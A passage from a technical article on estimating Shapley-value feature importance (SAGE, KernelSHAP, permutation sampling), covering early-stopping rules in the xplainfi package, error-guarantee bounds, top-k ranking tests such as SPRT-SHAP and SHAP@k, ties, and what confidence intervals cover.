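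| 64 orders | 187 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 100% |
| Kernel, 192 coalitions | 194 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 100% |

The budget counts coalitions for the kernel method and orders for the other, so comparing rows with the same budget would be misleading. At about 130 evaluations, sampling orders gives the lower error. At about 190, the kernel method has a slightly lower error but uses slightly more evaluations, so neither method is clearly better.

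The ranking from 16 orders per hour was good, but it combines all 100 hours and so uses about 1,600 orders. The scores for individual hours were still off by nearly half their typical size. The kernel method with 16 coalitions had an error above 1, which is worse than reporting zero for everything, yet it still found the top feature in three runs out of four. A sample large enough for ranking may therefore be far too small for reporting the scores themselves. With eight groups, enumeration takes only three times as much computation as the 16 orders.

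According to Fumagalli and colleagues, a 2025 benchmark by Witter and coauthors found four methods the most accurate: KernelSHAP, its leverage-score version, permutation sampling, and a method that fits boosted trees to the coalition values and corrects the remaining error. ProxySPEX, another tree-based method from 2025, beat KernelSHAP with fewer than 5p evaluations but only matched it with more. Fumagalli and colleagues report that PolySHAP had lower mean squared error than both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling in their own benchmarks.

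In experiments from December 2026, Liu and colleagues retrain models after deleting the top-ranked features and measure how much performance drops. The exact Shapley ranking did best on this test in only one of the four settings where they could compute it, so the results are weak evidence of which estimator comes closest to the exact scores.

In Burk and colleagues' tests on bike-sharing data, the sage package, which uses kernel SAGE, reportedly gave a different pattern of importance from the permutation implementations of SAGE in xplainfi and fippy. With the same model, loss, rows and background samples, the two methods should approach the same scores, so a lasting difference would point to the settings or to how each package fills in the features left out of a coalition. Enumerating all the coalitions on a smaller set of features gives exact scores to check each package against.

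### When to use which

If v(S) can be computed exactly, or on the same rows every time, paired KernelSHAP with leverage-score sampling is a strong choice for budgets of at least several times p. It can stop after any number of coalitions, not only at the end of an order, and its evaluations can all run in parallel. PolySHAP may improve on it if the model has important interactions among three or more features.

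Sampling orders in reversed pairs is the better choice when estimating the precision of the scores matters as much as estimating the scores themselves, because the original KernelSHAP has no simple variance formula. Covert and Lee estimate its variance by comparing several smaller runs, which assumes that the variance keeps falling in proportion to 1/n. Sampling orders also gives a score of exactly zero to features that the model ignores.

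For SAGE with one row per evaluation, sampling feature orders is better when importance is spread over many features or the outcome is very noisy, and kernel SAGE is better when a few features out of many carry most of the signal. SVARM and Adalina are mainly for problems with thousands of players, such as scoring training examples, where a regression would need too much memory and one complete order can use up the whole evaluation budget.

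## Stopping when the variance is small enough

The number of permutations an estimate needs depends on how much the contributions vary, which is unknown before sampling starts. As the estimator runs, the spread of the sampled contributions gives a standard error for every score. A program can therefore keep drawing permutations until the standard errors are small enough relative to some reference value.

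### The range-scaled rule

Covert and colleagues compare them with the range of the scores. Their rule ends the sampling once

max over j of ( σ_j / √m ) < t × ( largest estimated score − smallest estimated score )

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j's contribution, estimated from the permutations drawn so far, and t is a tolerance. Covert and colleagues give t = 0.01 as an example. With that value, sampling ends when the least certain score has a standard error below 1% of the range.

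Dividing the standard error by the range of the scores makes the rule independent of units. If someone changes the outcome from meters to centimeters, the squared errors, the SAGE scores and their standard errors all become 10,000 times larger. A fixed limit on the standard error would then be far stricter, but the ratio of standard error to range stays the same. The range also suits bar charts of the scores, where 1% of the difference between the longest and shortest bars is barely visible. Dividing each standard error by the feature's own score would also remove the units, but a feature with a score near zero could keep the program running indefinitely.

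### How many permutations the rule implies

Solving the inequality for m gives

m > ( σ / (t × range) )²

where σ is the largest of the standard deviations. In the three-feature game, the contributions of features 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 2, and the exact scores of 6, 4 and 0 have a range of 6. With t = 0.01 the right side is (2 / 0.06)², or 1,111.1, so the rule needs 1,112 permutations. That takes 3,337 coalition evaluations for a game with eight coalitions.

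| Tolerance t | Permutations | Coalition evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 136 |
| 0.025 | 178 | 535 |
| 0.01 | 1,112 | 3,337 |
| 0.005 | 4,445 | 13,336 |

Even the loosest tolerance in the table takes more evaluations than the eight that would give the exact scores.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so a game with 50 features and the same ratio of σ to range also needs 1,112 permutations, which take 55,601 evaluations. At a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives 10,000 permutations if σ is as large as the range and 100 if σ is a tenth of the range.

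A short pilot run can estimate σ and the range for planning a longer run. If the contributions are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 50 permutations is typically off by about 20%, and the planned number of permutations is off by about the same percentage. With only ten permutations, the typical error is nearly 50%.

σ also depends on how many rows each permutation evaluates. For the model f = 2x1 + x2, the scores are 4 and 1, so t = 0.01 requires a standard error below 0.03. Covert and colleagues' algorithm uses one random row per permutation, which gives a σ of about 6.3, so the rule needs about 44,000 permutations. It needs only about 11 in xplainfi, where every permutation uses all 400 test rows and σ is about 0.1.

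Either way, the rule limits only the error from sampling permutations. On a test set of 400 rows, the score of x1 typically still differs from its population value by 0.3, or 10% of the range.

Covert and colleagues also used the rule to produce reference scores for comparing the speed of SAGE with that of averaging single-row explanations. They treated the scores from a run stopped at t = 0.01 as correct. Those scores have standard errors of up to 1% of their range, so the comparison can't measure errors much smaller than that. This hardly affects their conclusion, since the numbers of model evaluations the two methods needed differed by a factor of at least 100.

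### The rule in xplainfi

xplainfi uses the same inequality, and mlr-org's guide describes it as equivalent to the rule in the Python package fippy. The source code, *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE) Base Class*, draws all the permutations up to the maximum before it evaluates any. It then works through them in groups, whose size is the check interval, and does the following for each group:

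1. Evaluate the coalitions along each permutation in the group.
2. Add each contribution to a running sum for its feature, and its square to a second running sum.
3. Compute the average and the standard error for every feature from the two sums, and save them in a history.
4. If early stopping is on and the run has reached the minimum number of permutations, divide the largest standard error by the range and stop if the result is below the threshold.

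The check takes almost no compute, since it needs only two stored numbers per feature. The code also requires at least two entries in the history, so with a check interval of ten and a minimum of ten, it can stop after 20 permutations at the earliest.

If all the estimated scores are equal, their range is zero and the ratio is undefined, so the code compares the standard error with the threshold instead. This works for a model that ignores all its features, because every score and standard error is zero. But if the features are useful and their scores all tie, the result depends on the units. At a threshold of 0.01, a standard error of 0.5 would fail, but the same error in units a thousand times larger would be 0.0005 and pass. This seldom matters because exact ties are rare with real losses.

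The way the package handles repeated data splits matters more. When a user asks for several splits, such as the five folds of a cross-validation, the package fits a model on each one but applies the stopping rule only to the first, then uses the same number of permutations for the rest. According to the guide, this avoids some computational overhead. But the models differ, and one whose contributions vary twice as much relative to the range needs four times as many permutations to meet the same threshold. The code already computes standard errors for the later splits and then discards them, so checking each split separately would add very little computation beyond any extra permutations.

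### Defaults that leave nothing to stop

In version 1.1.0, the default minimum and maximum were both ten permutations, so early stopping saved no computation with these defaults. Lukas Burk's manual for the package lists the same two defaults for version 1.2.0, from July 2026, with a threshold of 0.01 and a check after every permutation. mlr-org's change log for that version lists no changes to the stopping rule.

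Early stopping is also off by default in the two classes that users call, one for marginal and one for conditional SAGE, although the guide describes it as enabled by default. It is on by default only in the abstract class they are built on. In the guide's example, which uses 15 permutations, the rule could skip at most five permutations, and under the manual's defaults it doesn't run.

The package's output includes a field for whether the run converged, but the package sets it to true only if early stopping is on. After a default run, the field is therefore false, however precise the scores are. If a user turns early stopping on and keeps the other defaults, the package checks for convergence only once, after the tenth and final permutation, so the check can set the field but cannot shorten the run.

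Ten permutations rarely meet the 1% threshold, because the formula requires the largest σ to be below about 3.2% of the range. In the three-feature game it is 33%. A user who wants early stopping to save work should raise the maximum well above the minimum. In contrast, the documentation of *shapr*, another R package, which explains single predictions, describes a default with no upper limit on the number of coalitions.

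### Stopping by luck

The rule relies on an estimate of σ, which can be far too low when it comes from a handful of permutations. In the three-feature game, each permutation gives the features either 8, 2 and 0 or 4, 6 and 0, with equal probability. One time in four, the first three permutations all give the same scores, so the estimated variance is zero and the rule is satisfied. The program then reports those scores with standard errors of zero, although the exact scores are 6, 4 and 0. Two of the scores are off by a third of the true range, and in half of these cases the top two features are also in the wrong order.

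Raising the minimum number of permutations helps, because ten permutations are all of the same kind in only one run out of 512. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because an estimated variance of zero is below any tolerance.

xplainfi began with a minimum of three, when Burk added the rule in version 0.2.0 in November 2025. In the change log for version 1.0.0, from January 30, 2026, mlr-org (2026) reports raising it to ten because three had led to "spurious early stopping." (A default of three survives in parts of the 1.1.0 source code, but the ten set when a user creates the SAGE object normally overrides it.) The reuse of the first split's count made the old minimum riskier. If the first of five splits stopped after three permutations, the other four did too, and the final average rested on 15 permutations in total.

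The guide's example of a stricter setting halves the threshold to 0.005 but still lowers the minimum to five. In the three-feature game, this setting has a 1 in 16 chance of stopping after five identical permutations, so in this respect it is less strict than the default.

This can happen even when the contributions aren't identical. Suppose two features share a bonus, so that one's contribution rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, and the contributions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the range. The rule should then take 25 permutations, but with a minimum of three, it stops at the first check about one time in six. This is partly because xplainfi divides by m instead of m − 1, which makes the estimated variance a third too low on average after three permutations.

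A minimum of ten can still be too low when a feature's contribution differs only in rare permutations. Suppose there are 20 features, and a coalition is worth 10 if it contains feature 1 and at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. For example, feature 1 could be an amount of money whose currency can be inferred from any other feature. If feature 1 enters first, which happens in one permutation out of 20, the second feature to enter gets the 10. Otherwise feature 1 gets it. The exact score of feature 1 is 9.5, and each of the others scores about 0.03.

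In 60% of runs, feature 1 never enters first in ten permutations. Every sampled contribution is then 10, so the program estimates a variance of zero and stops with a score of 10. The error of 0.5 is about 5% of the range, five times the tolerance. With the true σ of 2.2, the formula gives a required sample of about 530 permutations. Sampling permutations in reversed pairs barely changes the risk, because feature 1 still never enters first in 59% of runs with five pairs.

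In this game, the minimum would have to be 90 permutations to bring the chance of missing the rare case below 1%. Published results rarely show errors of this kind. In their simulation study, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen count the approximation over coalitions as part of the estimation error but evaluate only the total error of the scores, so their results don't show how much of the error came from that approximation.

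Checking the estimated variance after every permutation gives a run many chances to stop when that estimate happens to be low. Such stops affect how often an interval computed afterward contains its target, and avoiding them requires a stopping rule designed for repeated checks.

### What the range hides

Suppose the three-feature game gains a fourth feature that adds 100 to every coalition. The contributions of features 1 and 2 haven't changed, but the range is now 100 instead of 6. A tolerance of 1% of the range allows a standard error of 1, and the formula gives five permutations instead of 1,112.

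With a minimum of ten, the standard errors of the first two features are about 0.63 when the program stops. That is 11% of feature 1's score and 16% of feature 2's, and about one run in 20 puts the two in the wrong order. The errors would be hard to see in a bar chart next to a bar of length 100, but they make the run a poor basis for choosing between features 1 and 2, even though the program reports convergence.

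In SAGE with one random row per permutation, a dominant feature usually has a large variance, which keeps the program running longer. The smaller features' scores are still much less precise relative to their size. For the model f = 10x1 + x2, with independent features of variance 1 and an outcome equal to the model's output, the scores are 100 and 1. The σ of x1 is about 142, so the rule stops the program after about 20,600 permutations. The standard error is then 1% of the score for x1 and 10% for x2.

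The range can also be too narrow. Removing feature 3 from the original three-feature game changes nothing about the other two features, since feature 3 never adds any value. But the lowest score is now 4 instead of 0, so the range falls from 6 to 2 and the number of permutations needed rises from 1,112 to just over 10,000. If the two remaining features were equally important, the true range would be zero, and the estimated range would be only sampling error and shrink as fast as the standard error. The ratio would stay large, and the program would almost always run to its maximum.

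Dividing by the total v(all) − v(none) instead of the range avoids the second problem. The total is 10 in this game whether or not feature 3 is included, and a program that evaluates every permutation on the same rows can compute it from the first one. This rule would take just over 400 permutations at t = 0.01. A dominant feature is still a problem, since its large score also raises the total. For a decision about particular features, a limit on their standard errors in units of the loss is more useful, although the user then has to decide how much loss matters.

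### Watching the average settle

Another common approach is to watch the estimates instead of the variance. Sampling stops when no score has changed by more than a small amount over the last few permutations, or when someone looking at a plot sees that the curves are flat. This works with any estimator and needs no variance formula, but it tends to stop too soon.

The reason is in how an average updates. If the average contribution after m permutations is A and the next contribution is D, the new average is

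A + (D − A) / (m + 1)

The difference D − A is typically about σ, so the average moves by about σ/m. Its error is about σ/√m, which is much larger. Over a window of w further permutations, the typical movement is

σ × √( w / (m (m + w)) )

For a fixed window, this also shrinks in proportion to 1/m once m is large. The table gives the typical values for feature 1 in the three-feature game, where σ is 2.

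| Permutations so far | Movement over the next one | Movement over the next ten | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00063 | 0.020 |

Each tenfold increase in permutations reduces the average's movement by a factor of about ten but its error by a factor of only about three, so the average looks increasingly settled relative to its accuracy.

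Suppose a program stops when the average moves by less than 0.06, which is 1% of the range. If it checks the movement from each permutation to the next, it stops after about 33 permutations, when the standard error is nearly 6% of the range. If it compares averages ten permutations apart, the typical movement doesn't fall below 0.06 until about 100 permutations, when the standard error is 3.3% of the range. Many runs stop well before that, because the movement can be small by chance. In 18% of runs, the average after 20 permutations is exactly what it was after ten. A program that checks single steps would need a tolerance of about 0.03% of the range to match the precision of the range-scaled rule.

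A window that grows with the run works better. The difference between the averages after m and 2m permutations has a standard deviation of σ/√(2m), which is also the standard error of the average after 2m. Comparing the current estimate with the one from halfway through the run therefore gives a fair idea of the size of the remaining error. But this is a single random difference, and if it is normally distributed, its magnitude is less than a tenth of its standard deviation about 8% of the time. The standard error is much more stable because it uses every contribution in the run.

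Convergence plots have the same weakness, because a running average flattens whether or not it is close to the exact score. xplainfi's plot draws each feature's running average with a band of one standard error on either side. The band is more informative than the curve, but it is unreliable when the variance estimate is. In the example with 20 features, the plot would show a flat line at 10 with a band of zero width until a permutation placed feature 1 first.

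Plotting two runs with different random seeds is a useful check. The typical gap between them is about 1.4 times the standard error of either run and shrinks at the same rate. In the 20-feature example, two independent runs of ten permutations would differ in about half of the cases, which would expose a problem that can't be seen in either run alone.

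## Stopping rules with an error guarantee

The range-scaled rule puts no limit on the probability that the reported scores are wrong. A rule with an error guarantee does. The user chooses a failure probability δ before the run, and usually an error ε as well. The guarantee then takes one of two forms:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the exact score.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the ranking is right, either for all the features or for the top K.

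Both forms cover only the error from sampling orders, not the uncertainty from the data or from training the model. The first form also limits ranking errors, because if every score is within ε of its exact value, any two features whose exact scores differ by more than 2ε appear in the right order.

### A sample size fixed in advance

The simplest guarantee needs only the range r of the contributions, meaning the gap between the largest and smallest values they could take. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, states that for m independent orders

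P( |estimate − exact score| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·e^(−2mε²/r²)

This covers one feature. The probability that at least one of p features fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so it is enough to hold each feature to δ/p. Setting the right side equal to δ/p and solving for m gives

m = r² / (2ε²) × ln(2p/δ)

The orders can serve all the features at once, because adding up the failure probabilities doesn't require the features' estimates to be independent.

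Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derived the version for a single player using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of orders m. They were responding to the 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada, which had chosen m from the normal distribution. For finite m the average is only approximately normal, and the error of that approximation depends on the unknown distribution of the contributions.

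In the three-feature game, let ε be 0.1 and δ be 5%. The number of orders the formula gives depends on what we know about the contributions beforehand. If we know only that v lies between 0 and 10, a contribution could be anywhere from −10 to 10, so r is 20 and the number is 95,750. If we also know that adding a feature never lowers v, r is 10 and the number is 23,938. The actual contributions of features 1 and 2 each have a range of 4, which would give 3,830. The normal approximation, adjusted for three features in the same way, gives about 2,300.

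The number of features, p, has little effect on m because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 3 features to 50 raises m by about 60%, while halving ε quadruples m. Li and colleagues remove the logarithm of p for their coalition-sampling estimator by bounding the combined error of all the scores in one step instead of adding up failure probabilities.

The range r is a bigger problem, because SAGE contributions under squared error have no upper limit unless the outcomes and predictions are bounded. If both lie between 0 and 1, r is 2. With 50 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the formula then requires about 152,000 orders, or 7.6 million coalition evaluations.

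Authors sometimes prove an error bound and then use far fewer orders than it requires. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *From Points to Coalitions*, score groups of training examples with sampled orders and prove a Hoeffding bound for all the groups together. They write that 256 orders are enough in practice. With ten groups and δ = 5%, their bound allows an error of 0.43 after 256 orders, even in the most favorable case, where values lie between −1 and 1. The scores may well be more accurate, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

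### Bounds that use the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst variance that the range allows, which is r²/4. When r is 20, that is 100, but the contributions in the three-feature game have a variance of only 4. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance V of the sampled contributions instead. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − exact score| ≤ √( 2V·ln(3/δ) / m ) + 3r·ln(3/δ) / m

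The first term resembles an ordinary confidence interval. The second depends on the range, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so it matters less and less as sampling goes on. For p features, δ/p again replaces δ. These are the orders needed in the three-feature game for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%:

| Range assumed | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95,750 | about 9,350 |
| 10 | 23,938 | about 6,920 |
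| 4 | 3,830 | about 5,330 |

The saving is tenfold when the assumed range is far too wide, but there is none when the range is exact, because contributions that are 4 or 8 with equal probability have the largest variance possible for a range of 4.

The second term also protects against the lucky stops described in the previous section. In the 20-feature game, if feature 1 never enters first in ten orders, its observed variance is zero and its score is off by 0.5. The empirical Bernstein bound after those ten orders is about ±21, which is too wide to be useful but does cover the error. If the observed variance stayed at zero, the bound would take about 425 orders to fall to ±0.5, and the probability that feature 1 never enters first in 425 orders is less than one in a billion.

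Both bounds hold for a number of orders chosen in advance. The observed variance is only available during sampling, so a program has to check repeatedly whether it can stop, and these checks affect the guarantee.

### Two kinds of repeated checking

Repeated checks are most harmful when the program stops because a result looks significant. Suppose two features are equally important, and a program periodically tests at the 5% level whether their scores differ. A single test finds a false difference 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false difference is about 19% with ten evenly spaced tests and about 37% with 100. If the program samples until it finds a difference, it will eventually find one. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

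Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is much safer, because the decision depends on the estimated variance and not on the estimate itself. If the contributions are normally distributed, the estimate and its estimated variance are independent, so the stopping rule doesn't favor high or low estimates. The program still tends to stop when the variance estimate happens to be too low, which makes the interval slightly too narrow.

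In 1965, Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved that this problem vanishes in the limit. Their rule samples until a 95% interval has half-width d. As d shrinks to zero, the probability that the interval contains the true mean approaches 95% for any distribution with a finite variance. The average sample size also approaches the size needed if the variance were known. In 1992, Peter Glynn and Ward Whitt extended the result to several estimates at once and to many other kinds of simulation. Their result requires the variance estimate to converge to the true variance with probability 1.

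The limit is a poor guide to a run of ten or twenty orders. In the 20-feature game, feature 1's scores have both low variance and a wrong average when it never enters first. A rule that may stop after ten orders gives feature 1 an interval of zero width around the wrong score in 60% of runs, so the interval contains the exact score at most 40% of the time. A stricter tolerance doesn't change this, so the theorem doesn't help the range-scaled rule with a fixed minimum in this game.

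Chow and Robbins avoided this by adding 1/m to the estimated variance. With zero observed variance, their rule then can't stop before m reaches 1.96/d. For d = 0.1 this is 20 orders, and 36% of samples of that size still lack the rare case. For d = 0.02 it is 98 orders, and 0.7% of samples lack it. Coverage approaches 95% as d shrinks, but at d = 0.1 it is still far below that.

### Intervals that hold at every check

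A confidence sequence gives an interval after every order, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the exact score, however long the run lasts. The program can therefore stop for any reason and report its latest interval, which is valid even if a person ended the run because the plot looked flat.

A simple way to build one is to divide δ among the checks. If the check after m orders gets a failure probability of δ/(m(m + 1)), all the failure probabilities together add up to δ, even over infinitely many checks. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each interval a half-width of

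r × √( ln( 2m(m + 1)/δ ) / (2m) )

Suppose we want to know whether feature 1 in the three-feature game scores higher than feature 2. In each order we record the difference between their contributions, which has a mean of 2. If we know that each contribution lies between 0 and 10, the difference has a range of 20. With δ = 5% and a check allowed after every order, the half-width falls below 2 after about 860 orders, so the interval excludes zero at around that point. With a single check planned in advance, 185 orders would bring the half-width down to 2, so allowing a check after every order takes nearly five times as many orders here.

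Checking less often narrows the interval, and so does using the observed variance in place of the range. Even so, an interval that must hold at every m has to shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√m.

### Why rankings need the variance of a difference

Many users care more about which features come first than about the scores themselves. Whether an estimate ranks features i and j correctly depends on the difference between their estimated scores. Write D_i and D_j for their contributions in one order. The variance of the difference is

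Var(D_i − D_j) = Var(D_i) + Var(D_j) − 2·Cov(D_i, D_j)

Ignoring the covariance can understate the chance of ranking two features the wrong way round. In the three-feature game, including it raises the standard deviation of the difference between features 1 and 2 from 2.8 to 4 per order. After ten orders, the normal approximation gives a 5.7% chance of a wrong ranking with the covariance and 1.3% without it. The exact figure is 5.5%.

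A program that samples complete orders can easily estimate the variance of the difference between two features' contributions by keeping a running sum of squared differences for each pair, alongside the scores. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and updating their sums takes almost no compute compared with the model evaluations.

### SPRT-SHAP and StableSHAP

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, propose two algorithms that sample until the order of the top K features is settled, or only which features are in the top K. They mainly study explanations of single predictions.

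Both algorithms rely on a test that starts with the top-scoring feature and compares it with every feature below it. The test accounts for the possibility that a feature leads by luck. In the simplest case, the runner-up is the hardest to distinguish from the leader, and for an error level of 10% the leader's score must exceed the runner-up's by at least 1.64 standard errors of the difference. If the leader passes, the test moves on to the second feature, and so on down to the Kth.

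SPRT-SHAP is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 for data that arrive over time. It works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 coalitions and estimate the scores with KernelSHAP.
2. Estimate the variance of each score by resampling the coalitions 250 times.
3. For each pair that matters, divide the likelihood of the data if the leading feature is truly ahead by the likelihood if it isn't.
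4. Stop if every ratio exceeds (1 − β)/α, where α is the error level and β, set to 0.2, is the accepted chance of missing a real difference. Otherwise, draw another 1,000 coalitions and repeat, up to 50,000.

For α = 0.1 the threshold is 8. When the runner-up is the closest rival and z is the lead in standard errors, the ratio simplifies to e^(z²/2) / (2Φ(z)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The ratio reaches 8 at z = 2.35. The leader must therefore be 2.35 standard errors ahead instead of 1.64, which takes about twice as many samples.

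Goldwasser and Hooker state that this test remains valid at any number of samples, which seems too strong. Wald's guarantee requires both hypotheses to be fixed before sampling, whereas SPRT-SHAP sets the alternative to the difference it has just observed. The test then amounts to a fixed threshold on z, and the z for two tied features will eventually cross any such threshold. With evenly spaced checks, a threshold of 2.35 keeps the error for a tied pair at 10% for about 15 checks, but the limit of 50,000 coalitions allows 50 checks.

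StableSHAP uses separate random coalitions for each feature, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, so the estimates are independent. It begins with 100 samples per feature. If the test can't separate features i and j, the algorithm estimates how many samples would be enough:

n = ( z / (gap between the estimates) )² × ( σ_i² + σ_j² )

Here z is 1.64 for α = 0.1, and σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations of single contributions. The algorithm discards the old samples for those two features, draws new ones and tests again, with a limit of 10,000 samples per feature. In the experiments, the more variable feature of the pair got more of the samples. (The text describes a test based on p-values, but the printed algorithm shows the likelihood ratio from SPRT-SHAP.)

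Discarding the old samples makes the new test independent of the failed one, but the chance of error still grows with each test. Two independent tests at the 10% level can give at least one false result up to 19% of the time.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested both algorithms on neural networks trained on five datasets. They explained 30 rows from each dataset, ran every explanation 50 times, and counted how often a supposedly settled result differed from the most common one. The table shows the highest error rate among the 30 rows for K = 5 and α = 0.1.

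| Dataset | Features | StableSHAP, order | StableSHAP, set | SPRT-SHAP, order | SPRT-SHAP, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 6% | 6% | did not converge | 0% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 10% | 10% | did not converge | 0% |
| Breast cancer (BRCA) | 20 | 10% | 10% | did not converge | 0% |
| German credit | 20 | 4% | 4% | did not converge | 0% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 30 | 6% | 4% | did not converge | 0% |

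No error rate exceeded α, including in the runs with K = 2 or α = 0.2. StableSHAP came close to α, with error rates up to 20% at α = 0.2. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often failed to finish. At α = 0.2 it determined the order of the top five features on only one dataset, and on the BRCA data it couldn't determine even the top two at either α.

These error rates look better than they should because they cover only rows for which the algorithm finished in at least 90% of runs. That excludes the rows with the closest scores, where errors are most likely. The census dataset has only 4,096 coalitions, so SPRT-SHAP could draw twelve times that number without settling the order of the top five features.

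These tests need care when applied to SAGE with complete orders because they assume independent estimates. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that KernelSHAP violates this assumption slightly, and complete orders can violate it much more, as the three-feature game shows. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version that allows for correlation but rejected it because it depends on an assumption that users can't check. A simpler approach is to test each pair of features using the variance of the difference between their estimates, and to divide α among the pairs and the checks.

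### Ties

Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, describe a tie that no amount of sampling can break. They use Shapley values to measure how much each of seven databases helps a search that ranks families of materials by band gap, an electronic property. Two of the databases rank the families identically, so they are interchangeable in every coalition and have the same exact score, 0.0539.

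All 128 coalition values had been computed, so the sampled scores could be checked against the exact ones. With 3,000 orders, the largest error among the seven scores was typically below 0.001. But the paper notes that sampling can't put the two databases in a strict order at any m. One estimate will usually be slightly higher, and each database comes out ahead half of the time. The average difference shrinks as fast as its standard error, so more sampling doesn't strengthen the evidence for either order.

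*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) uses interchangeable players as an example and concludes that no honest rule based only on the coalition values can tell them apart. Any rule that ranks them has to use other information, such as their names or column order.

A program that waits for the feature ranking to settle will run to its limit when two features are tied, or stop and wrongly rank one above the other. Near ties are a more common problem in practice. The number of permutations needed to separate two features grows with the inverse square of the gap between their Shapley values, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many permutations. A sensible rule lets the user choose a difference ε too small to matter and reports features closer than ε as tied.

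### Finding the top features

*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) builds such a tolerance into the search for the top k features. The paper gives the example of a lender, who must by US law tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reported feature has an exact score no more than ε below the kth highest. The reported features may be in the wrong order.

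SHAP@k stops when the highest upper interval limit among features outside the current top k exceeds the lowest lower limit among the top k by no more than ε. Not every interval has to be narrower than ε: a feature with a huge score can keep a wide one, because its place in the top k is not in doubt. After each check, the sampling version draws new samples only for the two features whose limits it compared.

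On four credit datasets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = one in a million, this reduced the number of model evaluations by a factor of 3.3 to 14.2. The largest reduction was on German credit data with 61 features, from about 398,000 evaluations to 28,000. The intervals are corrected for the number of features but not for repeated checking, so the true failure probability may be higher than one in a million.

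*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) instead reduces the variance of the differences by measuring every feature against the same coalition, because contributions measured this way tend to be positively correlated. Each round draws a random coalition, with every size from 0 to p equally likely, and measures what each feature adds to it, or what removing the feature would take away if it is already in. A round takes p + 1 evaluations.

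In the three-feature game, the difference between features 1 and 2 has a variance of 5.3 per round with this method, compared with 16 for a random order. Each feature's own variance is 4 in both cases. The method is therefore no better than random orders for estimating the scores, but it needs only a third as many rounds for the ranking. In the experiments, the method also had about the same mean squared error as random orders but was clearly better at finding the top features.

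Kolpaczki and colleagues then combined their sampling with the SHAP@k stopping rule, using k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 1%. The combination needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than SHAP@k in all ten games they tried. The table gives a comparison with enumeration for five of them. In these games, the value of a coalition is the performance of a random forest retrained on the coalition's features.

| Dataset | Features | All coalitions | SHAP@k | Combined method |
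|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 29,913 |
| Census income | 14 | 16,384 | 38,998 | 30,995 |
| Bike sharing | 15 | 32,768 | 4,850 | 3,982 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,536 | 15,124 | 12,000 |
| German credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 16,437 |

In six of the ten games, including the first two in the table, the combined method used more evaluations on average than there are coalitions. A program that stores coalition values would have had the exact ranking by then, including ties. The guarantee is worth the evaluations it requires in games like the last three, where the top features stand out well before the program has evaluated most of the coalitions.

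## Confidence intervals and what they cover

Covert et al. and the xplainfi developers use the same variance to decide when to stop sampling orders, but they disagree about whether it can also be used to construct a confidence interval. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated analyses in which it contains its target, and a 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%.

Covert and colleagues put 95% intervals around their SAGE scores, calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They justified these intervals with the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many contributions is roughly normal. They did not test how often the intervals contain the correct score.

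Burk and colleagues kept the stopping rule when they wrote xplainfi but left out the intervals. In their March 2026 paper, they call the intervals "confidence-like" and say their coverage is unclear. They also think that it would be wrong to give users unvalidated methods, and that too few studies have examined coverage for importance scores in general.

The central limit argument is sound but supports only a narrow claim. With enough orders, the interval surrounds the value the algorithm would reach if it kept drawing orders for the same model, rows and background samples. When the stopping rule ends a run at a tolerance of 1%, for example, no interval extends more than about 2% of the range of the scores to either side of its estimate. This holds whether the test set has 10,000 rows, like the one Covert and colleagues used for MNIST, or 100, like their German credit data. With 100 rows,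 the real uncertainty about a score is far larger than that. Burk and colleagues' caution is therefore justified, since few readers will take an error bar to describe only those 100 rows.

### Four possible targets

Burk and colleagues distinguish between the importance of features to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the process that generated the data. Importance to one fitted model has two versions, depending on whether the test set is fixed. The table shows which errors count for each target, and its last row shows which of these errors the variance between orders includes.

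| Target | Orders | Background samples | Test rows | Training data | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model on this test set | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| This model in the population | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The learning algorithm | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The population relationship | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Included in the variance between orders* | yes | partly | only with one row per order | no | no |

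The confidence interval only partly covers error from background sampling. Its variance includes noise from the background samples only if the program draws fresh samples for every coalition, not if it reuses one fixed set. Either way, the variance excludes the bias from a finite K.

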